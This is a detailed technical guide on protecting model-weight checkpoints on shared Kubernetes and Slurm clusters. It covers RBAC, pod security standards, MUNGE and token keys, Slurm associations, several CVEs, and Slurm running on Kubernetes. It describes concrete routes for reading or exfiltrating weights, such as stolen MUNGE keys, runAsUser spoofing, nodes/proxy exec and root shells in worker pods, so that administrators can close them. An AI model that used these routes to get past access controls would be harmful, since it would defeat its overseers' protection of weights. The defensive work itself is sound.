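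Each kubelet has its own interface, normally on port 10250, from which monitoring tools read measurements. For years, most of that interface required the single permission `nodes/proxy`, so administrators gave it to monitoring agents with only the `get` verb and regarded it as read-only. In early 2026, security researchers showed that `get` was enough to run commands in any pod on a reachable node, because the kubelet authorizes the opening GET request and doesn't check for `create` afterwards. The default settings of dozens of widely used software packages grant this permission (Kubernetes, 2026). On 28 January 2026, the Kubernetes project strengthened the warning about this in its documentation.

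This matters even if project A has its own nodes, because a monitoring agent normally runs on every node under one service account. A researcher from another project who becomes root on her own node may find the agent's token there. If the network lets her reach the kubelet on one of project A's nodes, she can use the token to run commands in the training pods on that node.

Narrower permissions for monitoring became a permanent part of Kubernetes in version 1.36. Upgrading doesn't by itself reduce access, because the kubelet still accepts the old, broader permission to keep existing tools working. Administrators have to find and replace each grant of the old permission. They should also check who has `nodes/checkpoint`, which lets its holder save the state of a running container. It isn't intended for model checkpoints, but the saved state of a training process may include weights from the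 node's memory.

Kubernetes normally stops anyone from creating or assigning a role with permissions they don't have. The `escalate` verb lifts the restriction on creating such roles, and `bind` lifts the restriction on assigning them. Google Cloud advises against giving a service account either verb, or any right to change roles.

Kubernetes suggests that administrators work from a weak account that can impersonate a stronger one, so they don't change something important by accident. A count of effective readers should still treat the weak account as having the strong account's access. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, a newer form, constrained impersonation, has been on by default as a beta feature since version 1.36. It lets administrators limit what an impersonator can do as well as whom it can impersonate. Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) schedules the stable version for 1.38.

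### What the pod standards protect

Kubernetes defines three security standards for pods. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline is meant to block known ways of gaining extra privileges while accepting ordinary pods. Restricted adds current good practice for hardening pods, which makes it compatible with fewer pods.

| Setting in the pod | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container, which switches off most isolation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
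| The node's own network, process list or shared memory | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `hostPath`, which mounts a directory of the node | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Capabilities (separate pieces of root's power) | A list of 13 that a pod may add | Drop all, then add back at most one, for low-numbered network ports |
| Running as root | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Other volume types, such as a direct NFS mount | Allowed | Only eight types, including claims and Secrets |
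| The system-call filter seccomp | Must not be switched off explicitly | Must be switched on |

An administrator applies a standard by putting a label on the namespace, such as `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted`. Two other labels, `warn` and `audit`, report violations without blocking them. Enforcement applies to pods but not to the Jobs that create them, so the API server may accept a researcher's Job and then reject every pod the Job tries to start. With the `warn` label, she sees a warning when she submits the Job.

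The Pod Security Standards mainly protect the node from the pod. They do much less to protect a checkpoint on a volume the pod may mount. Under Baseline, a researcher can run her container as root, and the 13 capabilities it allows include `DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets root ignore file permissions, and `SETUID`, which lets it switch to another user's UID. Restricted removes both capabilities and forbids UID 0, but accepts any other UID. If UID 5136 owns the checkpoint, she can set `runAsUser: 5136` in her pod spec and open the file as its owner, unless the storage system identifies her by something more reliable than the UID.

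Closing this gap takes an additional admission rule, which can be written with Kubernetes' built-in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy or an outside tool. In a project's namespace, the rule should require pods to run under one of the project's own UIDs and groups. It has to check the settings for both the pod and each container, because a container's setting overrides the pod's, as well as the fields that add extra groups. Tying the UID to the person who submitted the work is harder, because the Job controller usually creates the pod and the request carries the controller's name.

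Admission rules are objects in the cluster, so an intruder with enough rights can delete them. Kubernetes 1.37, released in August 2026, makes this harder with a beta feature that can load admission rules from files on the API server's machine (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026). Someone who has stolen an administrator's token but can't log in to that machine can't edit the files.

### Exceptions for GPUs and fast networks

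Using GPUs doesn't require a weaker pod security standard. A pod requests a number of GPUs, and a program called a device plugin makes them available in the container. Difficulties mostly come from the fast network and from outdated practices in research software.

| What the job wants | Forbidden by | Usual way to avoid an exception |
|---|---|---|
| To lock memory in place for the network card (`IPC_LOCK`) | Both | Raise the memory-lock limit for containers on the node |
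| The node's own network | Both | Give the pod its own network device through a plugin |
| The node's shared memory, for processes that exchange data | Both | Mount a memory-backed temporary volume at `/dev/shm` |
| A directory on the node's local drives | Both | Use a temporary volume, or a claim for a local volume |
| An image that runs as root | Restricted | Rebuild the image for an ordinary UID |

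The `IPC_LOCK` capability is relevant to RDMA, which lets InfiniBand cards read and write a program's memory directly. The program has to lock that memory so that it doesn't move. Adding the capability often doesn't help a container that runs under a non-root UID, because Linux normally discards it when the program starts. Raising the locked-memory limit works for both root and non-root containers and doesn't conflict with the Pod Security Standards.

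The software that installs GPU drivers and device plugins needs extensive access to the node, so it belongs in its own namespace, where only platform administrators can create pods. NVIDIA's tutorial on shared GPU clusters, described below, uses a separate namespace for these components.

Sometimes an exception is unavoidable, and the labels are too coarse for it. They can't express "Restricted, except for `IPC_LOCK`", and Kubernetes offers no standard between Privileged and Baseline because needs in that range vary so much between applications. An administrator can still keep the exception narrow:

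1. Create a separate namespace for the jobs that need it, and let only their owners create pods there.
2. Add an admission rule that repeats the restrictions of the normal standard but accepts `IPC_LOCK`.
3. Only then set the `enforce` label to `privileged`. Leave `warn` and `audit` at `restricted`, so that the log records every pod that departs from it.

Kubernetes can also exempt particular usernames, namespaces or runtime classes (named container runtimes) from its pod standards. These exemptions can easily cover more people than intended. A researcher chooses the runtime class in her pod description, so she can pick an exempt one unless another rule prevents it. Exempting a controller's account, such as the one that creates pods for Jobs, exempts everyone who can submit the workloads that controller handles.

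### Job queues and training operators

Researchers on large clusters rarely create pods one by one. Instead, a researcher creates an object that describes the training run, such as a run on 64 GPUs. A queue holds the work until enough GPUs are free. A training operator, a program that manages one kind of job, creates the necessary pods under its own service account.

When a researcher submits a training object, RBAC checks whether she may create that object, and then whether the operator may create pods. A researcher without permission to create pods can therefore still choose their image, volumes and service account through the template in her request. Reviewing only pod permissions can mislead, so a role review has to include permissions to create every kind of object that leads to a pod.

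The operator's own account is a bigger concern. Because it serves every project, it often has permission to create pods in every namespace, which makes it an effective reader of every checkpoint on the cluster. If the example cluster has one queue, one operator of this kind and a monitoring agent with `nodes/proxy`, project A has 27 effective readers after the split instead of 24. Nobody logs in as these three accounts in normal use, but anyone who can create a pod in the operator's namespace can run that pod under the operator's service account. If 20 developers can do so, the number of effective readers is higher still.

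Several measures limit the risk:

- Administrators can assign the operator's ClusterRole with a RoleBinding in each namespace it serves, instead of a ClusterRoleBinding. `project-a-weights` might then have its own copy of the operator, or none. Some operators watch the whole cluster by default and need a different setting for this.
- The operator should be in a namespace where researchers can't create pods, read Secrets or open shells.
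- It should also run on nodes without researchers' jobs. Kubernetes recommends this for any pod with a powerful account, because someone who escapes from a neighbouring container could take its token.
- The pod standards and UID rules must apply to the pods that the operator creates. An exemption for its account would apply to everyone who uses it.

A queue's limits on GPU use don't control access to data. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the team that submits a pod names its queue in a label. The label determines whose share of the GPUs the pod uses, but doesn't affect which volumes it can mount.

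### What happens to running jobs when someone loses a role

Removing a researcher's role doesn't stop her pods that are already running. RBAC checks requests to the API server, and a program doesn't make such a request when it reads a mounted checkpoint. The pods also run under a service account, which keeps its permissions when she loses hers. If a pod fails, the Job controller can use its own account to create a replacement. A Job she submitted on her last day may therefore go on reading checkpoints for weeks.

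Tightening the pod standard does not affect pods that are already running, because Kubernetes applies the standard when somebody creates a pod. An open shell can also stay open after the user loses permission, because the API server checks the permission when the connection begins.

To cut off the researcher's access quickly, an administrator should first remove her bindings so that she can't submit anything new. The administrator should then delete her Jobs and training objects, because their controllers would replace any pods deleted on their own. Deleting a pod also invalidates its short-lived token. Older tokens kept in Secrets don't expire, so the administrator has to replace any that she could have read, along with other keys in that namespace. Finding her work can take time because Kubernetes doesn't store the creator's username on a pod. The administrator needs the audit log or labels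 that the cluster added at submission.

### Namespaces, virtual clusters and separate clusters

All these rules depend on one API server and one set of administrators. Organisations that want stronger isolation between teams can give a team a virtual cluster or a separate cluster.

A virtual cluster gives a team its own API server, controllers and database, which run as ordinary programs on a host cluster. The team's pods run on the host cluster's nodes. NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* uses a tool called vCluster to set this up for three teams that share a single GPU. Each team can have full administrator rights in its own virtual cluster and install its own job types. Each team sees only its own pod, though all three pods run on the same machine.

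| What projects might share | Namespaces | Virtual clusters | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server and its database | Shared | Separate for each team, on a shared host cluster | Separate |
| Cluster-wide settings, such as job types and webhooks | Shared | Separate for each team | Separate |
| Nodes and their kernels | Shared, unless each project has its own nodes | The same | Separate, unless virtual machines share the hardware |
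| Administrators with access to everything | Shared | Shared on the host cluster | Separate only if the organisation appoints different people |
| The filesystem with the checkpoints | Often shared | Often shared | Often shared |

In NVIDIA's virtual cluster tutorial, the teams' containers run on one kernel, so its post overstates their isolation when it describes virtual clusters as having no lateral path between environments. The Kubernetes documentation notes that separate control planes don't solve security problems on the nodes, and NVIDIA itself recommends private nodes for teams that don't trust each other. NVIDIA's scheduler also doesn't enforce how memory is divided between pods that share a GPU. Some NVIDIA GPUs can divide it in hardware, using Multi-Instance GPU.

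A team with full rights in its virtual cluster can relabel its own namespaces, so the pod rules that restrict it have to be set on the host cluster's namespace, which the team can't change.

Namespaces are enough for projects in one organisation if members might be careless or curious but are unlikely to attack the node, and if one platform team can be trusted with access to everything. They add almost no overhead and leave all the GPUs in one pool. Reserved nodes and stronger container runtimes protect against attacks on the node better than a virtual cluster does. A virtual cluster is useful when a team needs administrator rights or its own version of cluster-wide software. It also limits the effect of mistakes, because an overly broad role inside it gives no direct access to other teams' objects.

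A separate cluster suits weights that should stay safe even if an intruder takes over the shared API server. According to Kubernetes (2021), this arrangement fully isolates the control plane. But if the new cluster mounts the old filesystem and has the same administrators, an intruder can still reach the checkpoints through either. Giving project A its own cluster, with three dedicated administrators replacing the shared eight, would cut its effective readers from 24 to 19, not counting service accounts. Those 19 would still include the four storage administrators unless the checkpoints moved to separate storage. Project A's GPUs would also sit idle whenever the project had no work for them.

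## Setting up Slurm accounts, partitions and administrators

Slurm users can't choose the UID their jobs run under, whereas people who write their own pod descriptions often can. If project A let its 28 evaluators run jobs under Slurm, they still couldn't read the checkpoints, as long as the files' group contained only the 12 researchers. The project would have 24 effective readers, counting administrators, instead of 52. This depends on Slurm running each job under the correct UID.

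### How Slurm knows who is asking

SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* describes how the Slurm controller uses MUNGE and its shared key to verify a researcher's UID, because the controller has no access to her login session. When she runs `sbatch`, the MUNGE service on the login node gets her UID from the kernel, puts it and her GID into a credential, and protects the credential with the key. The MUNGE service on the controller's machine checks the credential with its own copy of the key. A credential typically expires after 300 seconds.

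Since version 23.11, Slurm has also had its own method, `auth/slurm`, which works on the same principle. With this method, login nodes run a small daemon, `sackd`, that handles the credentials.

In both systems, the key that checks credentials can also create them. Anyone who copies the key can make a valid credential for any UID, including root's, and use it from any machine that can reach the controller. For example, a thief could steal project A's checkpoints by submitting a job as one of the 12 researchers and having it copy the files to a directory the thief can read. This wouldn't require the researcher's password or second factor, and the storage servers would receive an ordinary request from an authorised UID.

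An intruder who becomes root on a single login or compute node can get the MUNGE key. In February 2026, when MUNGE's developers announced a flaw that could expose the key (CVE-2026-25506), Tim Wickberg, NVIDIA's director of system software for Slurm, told Slurm sites to treat the flaw as if it let any local user become root.

| Secret | Machines that need it | Owner and file mode |
|---|---|---|
| MUNGE key | Controller, accounting database server, compute nodes, machines where users submit jobs | `munge`, 400 |
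| `slurm.key` or `slurm.jwks`, for `auth/slurm` | The same | Slurm's own user, 600 |
| Signing key for web tokens | Controller and accounting database server only | Slurm's own user or root, 400 |

Mode 400 lets only the owner read the file, and 600 also lets the owner change it. Neither mode protects other copies of the key. Administrators often put such keys into the disk image they install nodes from, or into a repository of configuration files. Everyone who can read the image, the repository or a backup of either has the key. An organisation with a test cluster and a production cluster should give each its own key. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes how to do this with MUNGE even when the clusters share an accounting database, by adding a separate key for traffic between clusters.

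Wickberg wrote that a site can't safely replace a stolen MUNGE key while the cluster is operating, or switch to `auth/slurm` while jobs are running. Replacing a key is much easier with `auth/slurm` because, since version 24.05, its `slurm.jwks` file can hold several keys with expiry dates, and the daemons can load a new one without all restarting at once. Canonical's *Key rotation* describes a tool that automates this by adding a new key alongside the old one, then retiring the old one. For a cluster that holds valuable weights, easier key replacement is a good reason to move to `auth/slurm` during planned maintenance, before anyone steals a key.

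### Web tokens

Slurm can also accept JSON Web Tokens, which web portals and automated tools use to submit jobs without a login session. A token names a user and carries a signature. Anyone who has the signing key can create a token for any user, so SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* equates the power to create tokens with "the power of root on a cluster".

Some organisations let their central login service sign the tokens. Slurm then trusts that service for every user and cannot limit a signing key to some users. If five people administer the login service and none of them is already on the list, project A has 29 effective readers instead of 24. A web portal that submits jobs for all users needs similar trust, so its administrators belong in the count too.

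By default, users can create tokens for themselves with `scontrol token`, and each lasts 1,800 seconds (30 minutes). An administrator can switch this off with `disable_token_creation` or cap how long a token lasts. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can submit jobs with a stolen token, but not how long those jobs run, because Slurm no longer needs the token once a job is in the queue.

A token also doesn't narrow its owner's access, so jobs that an AI agent submits with a researcher's token can open any file she can. Giving the agent its own Linux user is safer, because an administrator can then set its file permissions and job limits separately and see in the logs which jobs it submitted.

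### Associations and the setting that enforces them

Once Slurm has identified the user, it can check whether they may charge a job to a particular project, which Slurm calls an account. An association links a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition, and one user can have several associations. According to SchedMD's manual for *sacctmgr*, the command that manages associations, adding an existing user to another account creates a second association and leaves the first in place.

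Associations don't restrict who can run jobs unless an administrator sets `AccountingStorageEnforce`. Without it, Slurm follows only the rules in each cluster's configuration file, and the associations may serve for nothing more than reports on usage. The setting takes one or more options:

| Option | What it enforces | Other options it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| `associations` | A new job needs a matching association | None |
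| `limits` | Jobs must respect the limits on associations and quality-of-service levels | `associations` |
| `qos` | A job must use a quality-of-service level open to its association | `associations` |
| `safe` | A job starts only if its remaining budget of resource-minutes lets it finish | `associations`, `limits` |

A quality-of-service level (QOS) is a named set of limits and priorities. A site needs the `limits` option to enforce a QOS's limits and the `qos` option to control who can use it. The `nojobs` option stops Slurm from recording jobs in its accounting database, which would leave an investigator with much less evidence after a theft.

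Slurm authenticates people by UID but stores their associations by username, so reusing a username is risky. If a departed researcher's associations are still in the database, a newcomer with the same username gets them.

### A configuration for project A

Suppose the Slurm cluster is called `train`, and project A has 16 nodes with eight GPUs each. The administrator first adds `AccountingStorageTRES=gres/gpu` to the configuration file, `slurm.conf`, and restarts the controller, because Slurm doesn't count GPUs by default. These commands then create the QOS, the account and the first two users:

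```
sacctmgr add qos project_a
sacctmgr modify qos project_a set MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=64 MaxWall=7-0 Flags=DenyOnLimit
sacctmgr add account project_a Cluster=train QosLevel=project_a DefaultQOS=project_a
sacctmgr add user ana,ben Account=project_a Cluster=train Partition=project_a
```

- The first two commands create a QOS that lets each person use at most 64 of the 128 GPUs and each job run for at most seven days. With `DenyOnLimit`, Slurm rejects a job that is too large by itself, where it would otherwise leave the job waiting.
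- The third command creates the account and makes `project_a` its only QOS.
- The last one gives Ana and Ben associations that work only in the `project_a` partition. Nobody can add a partition to an existing association later, so it has to be there from the start.

The administrator then adds these lines to `slurm.conf`:

```
AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/slurmdbd
AccountingStorageEnforce=limits,qos
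EnforcePartLimits=ALL
PartitionName=general Nodes=gpu[017-128] Default=YES State=UP
PartitionName=project_a Nodes=gpu[001-016] AllowAccounts=project_a State=UP
```

The first line sends accounting records to Slurm's database daemon, and an existing cluster with associations will already have it. The second turns on enforcement and should be added only after every legitimate user has an association, because anyone without one can't run new jobs once it takes effect. `EnforcePartLimits=ALL` makes Slurm check a job against its partition's rules at submission. The last line restricts project A's nodes to jobs charged to its account. It depends on the second line, because without enforcement Slurm doesn't check that users belong to the accounts they name.

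To test the setup, someone outside the project, with an association only in the account `general`, should try to get in under each account:

```
sbatch --account=project_a --partition=project_a --gres=gpu:1 --wrap="hostname"
sbatch --account=general --partition=project_a --gres=gpu:1 --wrap="hostname"
```

Slurm should refuse both with the message "Invalid account or account/partition combination specified". Users at the Ohio Supercomputer Center see the same message when their job names a project they don't belong to. If the second job instead waits in the queue with the reason `AccountNotAllowed`, the rule is working but Slurm is applying it after submission. Ana should also run the first command. If hers fails too, the outsider's failure may have another cause, such as a misspelled partition.

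This test would have been useful to two administrators in *Why AllowAccounts not work in slurm-23.11.6* (2024), a slurm-users mailing list thread. Both had restricted a partition with `AllowAccounts` and included `root` in the list, yet people outside the listed accounts could still submit jobs. In Slurm, `root` is also the name of the top-level account, and another participant pointed out that `AllowAccounts` includes all sub-accounts, so listing `root` probably admits everyone. Neither administrator confirmed this explanation. A third reported that the setting had broken for him when he moved from version 22 to 23. An upgrade may therefore break a working rule, and repeating the outsider's test takes only a minute.

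### What these rules control

| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Can she charge a job to project A? | Her association, if Slurm enforces associations |
| Can the job run on project A's nodes? | The partition's `AllowAccounts` list |
| How many GPUs can it use, and for how long? | The limits on the QOS, the association and the partition |
| Which checkpoints can it open? | File permissions, by her UID and groups |

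Correct Slurm rules don't protect checkpoints if the checkpoint directory is open to the whole cluster. An outsider could read them by running a job in the `general` partition.

Slurm also can't confine the weights to project A's nodes. Ana's association with project A works only in that project's partition, but she probably has another association with `general`. A job she runs under that account has the same UID and groups, so it can load project A's checkpoints on a node shared with other users. Any of them who gains root on that node can read the weights from memory. Preventing this requires a storage-side rule, such as making project A's directory available only to project A's nodes.

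A QOS can also override the limit an administrator sets on a user's association. For most limits, Slurm checks the partition's QOS, then the job's QOS, then the user's association, and uses the first value it finds. In an example from SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the partition's QOS allows 20 running jobs and the user's association allows four, so the user can run 20. An administrator who wants to limit an AI agent to four running jobs should therefore check that no QOS the agent can use sets a higher limit.

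### Coordinators, operators and administrators

SchedMD's *User Permissions* (2020) describes three levels of special rights:

| Level | What the person can do | What this means for project A |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator of an account | Add users and sub-accounts, change limits up to those of the parent account, cancel or requeue the account's jobs | Can let people onto the project's nodes |
| Operator | Change any user or account in the database, appoint other operators, see jobs that privacy settings hide from others | Can let anyone onto any project's nodes, including herself |
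| Administrator | Do everything an operator can, and change anything on the controller as if she were root or Slurm's own user | Should count as an effective reader |

Making a project lead a coordinator spares the platform team a lot of routine requests. Dartmouth Research Computing & Data, for example, gives coordinators the commands to add and remove an account's users. Adding someone to a Slurm account doesn't by itself give them access to files. But some sites have scripts that build Linux groups from Slurm's account lists, and there a coordinator who adds someone to `project_a` also gives that person access to the checkpoints. Any operator at such a site could also add themselves and read the checkpoints.

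Slurm administrators should be counted even without such scripts. Slurm's own user account can create a web token for any user, and SchedMD gives administrators the same power over the controller as that account.

According to SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8, and 23.11.11 are now available* (2025), a mistake in the permission checks of Slurm's accounting system let a coordinator promote a user to administrator (CVE-2025-43904). SchedMD told its customers on 23 April 2025, offered them a patch on request, and released the three fixed versions on 7 May. Earlier versions in those series are vulnerable unless the site or its Linux distributor has added the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 4.2 out of 10. The risk grows with the number of coordinators. If all six projects on an unpatched cluster have one, six more people, or anyone who steals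 one of their logins, could become an administrator.

Ubuntu announced its fixed packages a year after SchedMD's release, so a site that relies on its distribution's updates may have run the vulnerable code for that year. Distributors also add fixes to older versions without changing the main version number, so an administrator has to compare the full package version with the distributor's list to know whether a cluster is safe.

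A similar flaw let operators alter administrators' accounts through the database (CVE-2026-65140). Wickberg announced the fixed versions, 26.05.4, 25.11.8 and 25.05.9, in September 2026. After two such flaws in a year and a half, it makes sense to give both roles only to people the organisation would trust as administrators.

The same release fixed a flaw involving `sbcast`, the Slurm tool that copies a file to all the nodes of a job. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could alter the list of groups sent with the copy and write to a path normally closed to her. The flaw gave only write access, but someone who can write into a researcher's directory may be able to plant code that later runs under the researcher's UID. Slurm's daemons set the UID and groups that the kernel checks, so a bug in them can undermine file permissions.

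These commands list everyone with special rights and all recent changes to project A's account:

```
sacctmgr list user format=User,AdminLevel
sacctmgr list account WithCoord format=Account,Coordinators
sacctmgr list transactions Accounts=project_a Start=2026-11-01
```

The third shows who made each change and when. Sites can configure Slurm to delete old transactions, so an administrator should check that Slurm keeps them for as long as an investigation might need them.

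### Site rules in submit plugins

Slurm's built-in settings can't express every rule. For the rest, a site can write a job submit plugin, usually a short Lua script, that the controller runs on each new job request. The plugin receives the request and the submitter's UID, and it can change the request or refuse it with a message.

An administrator can limit each user to one GPU of a particular model, such as a Tesla, but Slurm doesn't apply that limit to requests that don't name a model. A user who asks for two GPUs this way may get two Teslas. SchedMD provides an example plugin that closes this gap by rejecting any GPU request that doesn't name a model. A site could use a similar script to confine an AI agent's jobs to certain partitions or hours.

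A submit plugin can't control which files a job opens. It can search the batch script for the path of project A's checkpoints, but the program may build the path at runtime or read it from another file. A user can also start an interactive job and type the path afterwards. Users can get around some rules that do work at submission by changing a waiting job with `scontrol update`. The plugin handles such changes in a separate function, so these rules have to be in both the submission function and the modification function.

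Slurm also offers filters that run inside `sbatch` and the other submission commands. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* lists one that sends every job's options and environment variables to the system log. These filters are useful for setting defaults and keeping records, but users can avoid them by submitting jobs through another program. The log also needs protection, because researchers often keep object-store keys in environment variables, and anyone who can read those keys may be able to download the checkpoints.

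The controller runs the plugin's script as Slurm's own user, so anyone who can edit the script can do whatever that user can do.

### Removing someone from a project

When Ana leaves project A, an administrator or the project's coordinator deletes her association:

```
sacctmgr delete user name=ana account=project_a
```

According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. In Kubernetes, by contrast, pods keep running after their creator loses her role. The administrator should still check the Slurm queue after the deletion, because some versions of Slurm may refuse it until she has cancelled the active jobs. In that case, she can set Ana's `MaxSubmitJobs` limit to 0 to block new jobs before cancelling the active ones. Lowering a limit doesn't stop running jobs, so she still needs to delete the association.

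Deleting the association doesn't affect Ana's login, her files or her membership of the Linux group that owns the checkpoints. If she has another association, she can submit a new job a minute later under `general` and read the same checkpoints. If the cluster doesn't enforce associations, she doesn't even need another one. To end her access to the weights, the administrator should work in this order:

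1. Remove Ana from the Linux group. Once the machines have refreshed their group lists, her new jobs and login sessions start without it. Programs that are already running keep it.
2. Delete her association with project A, which cancels the jobs charged to it.
3. Cancel her jobs under other accounts with `scancel --user=ana`, because they may have started with the old group.
4. End her open sessions on the login nodes for the same reason.

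If the administrator did this in the reverse order, Ana could start a new job or session with the old group before losing her membership. If she owns the checkpoints her jobs saved, removing her from the group doesn't take away her access to them, so the administrator has to give those files a new owner or close the directory to her. She can also still read any copies in her home directory.

Slurm usually keeps a record that a removed user once had access. It marks a deleted association as deleted and displays it with the `WithDeleted` option. But if somebody deletes an association within 24 hours of its creation and it never ran a job, Slurm removes it from the database altogether. If a coordinator adds a friend for an afternoon and the friend runs no jobs, the only trace in Slurm may be in the list of transactions.

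## Running Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Some organisations run Slurm inside a Kubernetes cluster. Researchers still log in and submit jobs with `sbatch`, but the Slurm controller, login nodes and compute nodes are pods. Slurm's rules restrict people who submit work through Slurm but do little to stop someone who reaches those pods through Kubernetes.

### Why organisations combine them

Slurm schedules jobs on over 65% of the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*. Most organisations that train large models have years of job scripts and sharing policies written for Slurm. Kubernetes has become the standard way to manage GPU machines, with ready-made tools for drivers, monitoring and repairs. At a Slurm users' meeting in 2023, CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, argued that running Slurm and Kubernetes separately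 would mean maintaining two pools of machines. Google Cloud's *About Slurm on GKE* adds that Slurm training jobs can share a pool with services that run finished models.

Slinky is an open-source project from SchedMD, now part of NVIDIA. Its main tool, slurm-operator, creates Slurm's services as pods and replaces them when they fail. An administrator describes each service in a Kubernetes object:

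| Kubernetes object | What its pods run |
|---|---|
| `Controller` | `slurmctld`, which schedules jobs |
| `NodeSet` | `slurmd`, so each pod is one Slurm compute node |
| `LoginSet` | A login node |
| `Accounting` | `slurmdbd`, which keeps accounting records |
| `Restapi` | `slurmrestd`, Slurm's web interface |

NVIDIA uses slurm-operator on several of its own clusters, including some with over 1,000 GPU nodes and 8,000 GPUs. These clusters run language model training and multi-node inference every day. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, GPUs communicated as fast as under Slurm without containers, and a new cluster could run its first jobs within hours.

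This is good evidence that the design works at scale, but it is mostly about speed and maintenance. Jobs from different users on one worker still share a kernel, a container and its mounted filesystems, so NVIDIA goes too far in calling them "fully isolated". It bases that description on Slurm 25.11's ability to apply control groups inside the worker's container.

### One user's identity in both systems

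Suppose Ana, one of project A's 12 researchers, has UID 5136 and submits a training job on a Slinky cluster.

1. She connects to a login pod by SSH. A service called SSSD looks her up in the organisation's user directory, such as Active Directory, and Linux starts her session with her UID and groups.
2. She runs `sbatch`, and Slurm's own authentication method, `auth/slurm`, puts her UID into a credential. SchedMD's *Architecture* describes an option, `use_client_ids`, that lets Slurm accept this identity without looking her up again.
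3. The controller checks her association and the partition's rules, then picks a worker pod.
4. `slurmd` in that pod launches her program under UID 5136. An optional plugin can supply her user details there. As SchedMD's *nss_slurm* explains, Slurm sends her username, UID, main group, home directory and shell with each launch, so the worker needs no connection to the directory.
5. The program opens a checkpoint, and the kernel checks her UID and groups as it would on any Slurm cluster.

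Kubernetes has no record of Ana running a job. The worker pod existed before her job started and remains after it ends. Kubernetes applied RBAC and admission control when the operator created the pod, and it doesn't apply them again when Slurm starts a job there. If Ben's job runs in the same pod, a network policy can't allow his job different connections from Ana's.

The worker pod also has to start programs under every user's UID, so an administrator can't apply the admission rule that limits ordinary training pods to project A's UIDs. Red Hat (2026) tells administrators running Slinky on OpenShift, its Kubernetes product, to give the default service account in the `slurm` namespace a permission called `anyuid`. Anyone who can create pods in that namespace can then run one as UID 5136.

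### How Kubernetes rights bypass Slurm

Google Cloud's *Quickstart* recommends connecting the login pod to Google's cloud identity system, but this is optional. A user who skips it can open a shell in the login pod with `kubectl exec` and run a job from there with `srun`. She never logs in to Linux as herself, so Slurm gets the UID of the user the container runs as. SchedMD's *Installation Guide* similarly has the reader run test jobs from inside the controller pod.

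These are reasonable ways to test a new installation, but they become dangerous if researchers keep the permission afterwards. If the shell runs as root, its user can switch to Ana's UID and submit a job as her. Slurm's accounting records would attribute the job to Ana, and an investigator would need the Kubernetes audit log to find out who opened the shell.

A shell in a worker pod gives even more direct access because it normally runs as root, like `slurmd`. Anyone with the shell can switch to UID 5136 and copy the mounted checkpoints without submitting a job, so Slurm's associations, partition rules and job limits don't apply.

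In Red Hat's instructions, a Secret called `slurm-auth-slurm` holds Slurm's shared key, and `slurm-auth-jwths256` holds the signing key for web tokens. Anyone with access to the namespace's Secrets can use either key to act as any Slurm user without needing a shell. The keys work from any pod in the cluster unless a network policy blocks the connection.

| Right in the `slurm` namespace | What its holder can do |
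|---|---|
| `create` on `pods/exec` | Open a shell in a worker and act as any user there |
| `get`, `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | Copy Slurm's keys |
| `create` on `pods` | Start a pod with the workers' volumes and Slurm's keys |
| `patch` on `configmaps` | Change Slurm's settings or the scripts it runs around jobs |
| `patch` on `nodesets` or `controllers` | Change the workers' image and volumes, or the partition rules |

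In SUNK, CoreWeave's system for running Slurm on Kubernetes, ConfigMaps can hold prolog scripts, which run when a job starts, as well as settings. Slurm normally runs prologs as root, so anyone who can edit one can run commands as root in every worker that uses it. According to CoreWeave's *Parameters*, edits to these scripts take effect without a restart of the worker pods. Administrators may let many people edit ConfigMaps because they look harmless.

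A single careless role assignment can give a project many more effective readers. Suppose project A has 24 under Slurm, and the platform team gives 15 researchers the built-in `edit` role in the `slurm` namespace so that they can debug failed jobs. Three of the 15 belong to project A. The other 12 can now read its checkpoints without needing an association with the project or membership of its Linux group. This brings the total to 36 effective readers, or 37 with the operator's service account.

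Slurm can also weaken Kubernetes' protections. A researcher with no Kubernetes login can run any code in a worker pod. If her job can read a service account token in that pod, she can use the token to call the API server with the account's rights. SUNK leaves the token out of worker pods by default, and administrators of other systems should check that theirs do too.

### Keeping Kubernetes rights away from researchers

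Slurm's services should run in a namespace where researchers have no permissions. Red Hat puts the operator in one namespace, `slinky`, and the services in another, `slurm`. By default, the operator manages Slurm clusters in every namespace, but its `operator.namespaces` and `webhook.namespaces` settings can limit it to a list. An administrator should also check the operator's roles, because limiting the namespaces doesn't by itself reduce the operator's permissions.

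Only platform administrators should be able to open shells, create pods or read Secrets in `slurm`. Researchers can log in by SSH and read their jobs' output from files, as on any Slurm cluster. An administrator can check one researcher's rights like this:

```
kubectl auth can-i get secrets -n slurm --as=ana --as-group=researchers
kubectl auth can-i create pods -n slurm --as=ana --as-group=researchers
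kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=exec -n slurm --as=ana --as-group=researchers
kubectl auth can-i patch configmaps -n slurm --as=ana --as-group=researchers
kubectl auth can-i patch nodesets.slinky.slurm.net -n slurm --as=ana --as-group=researchers
```

Each command should print `no`. The administrator has to add an `--as-group` option for each of Ana's groups, because `kubectl` doesn't look them up and would miss any right she has only through an omitted group.

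The installation guide also describes a setting, `rootSshAuthorizedKeys`, that lets the holder of an SSH key log in to the login pod as root. This works even when SSSD is misconfigured, so it is useful in an emergency. But root on the login pod can read Slurm's shared key, so anyone with that SSH key can in effect read every project's checkpoints that Slurm users can open.

Group membership needs a single source. Otherwise, the organisation has one list of a project's members in its directory, another in Slurm's associations and perhaps a third in Kubernetes role bindings, and someone who leaves the project may be removed from only one of them. The simplest arrangement is to make one directory group the master list, bind Kubernetes roles to that group, and have a script update Slurm's associations from it.

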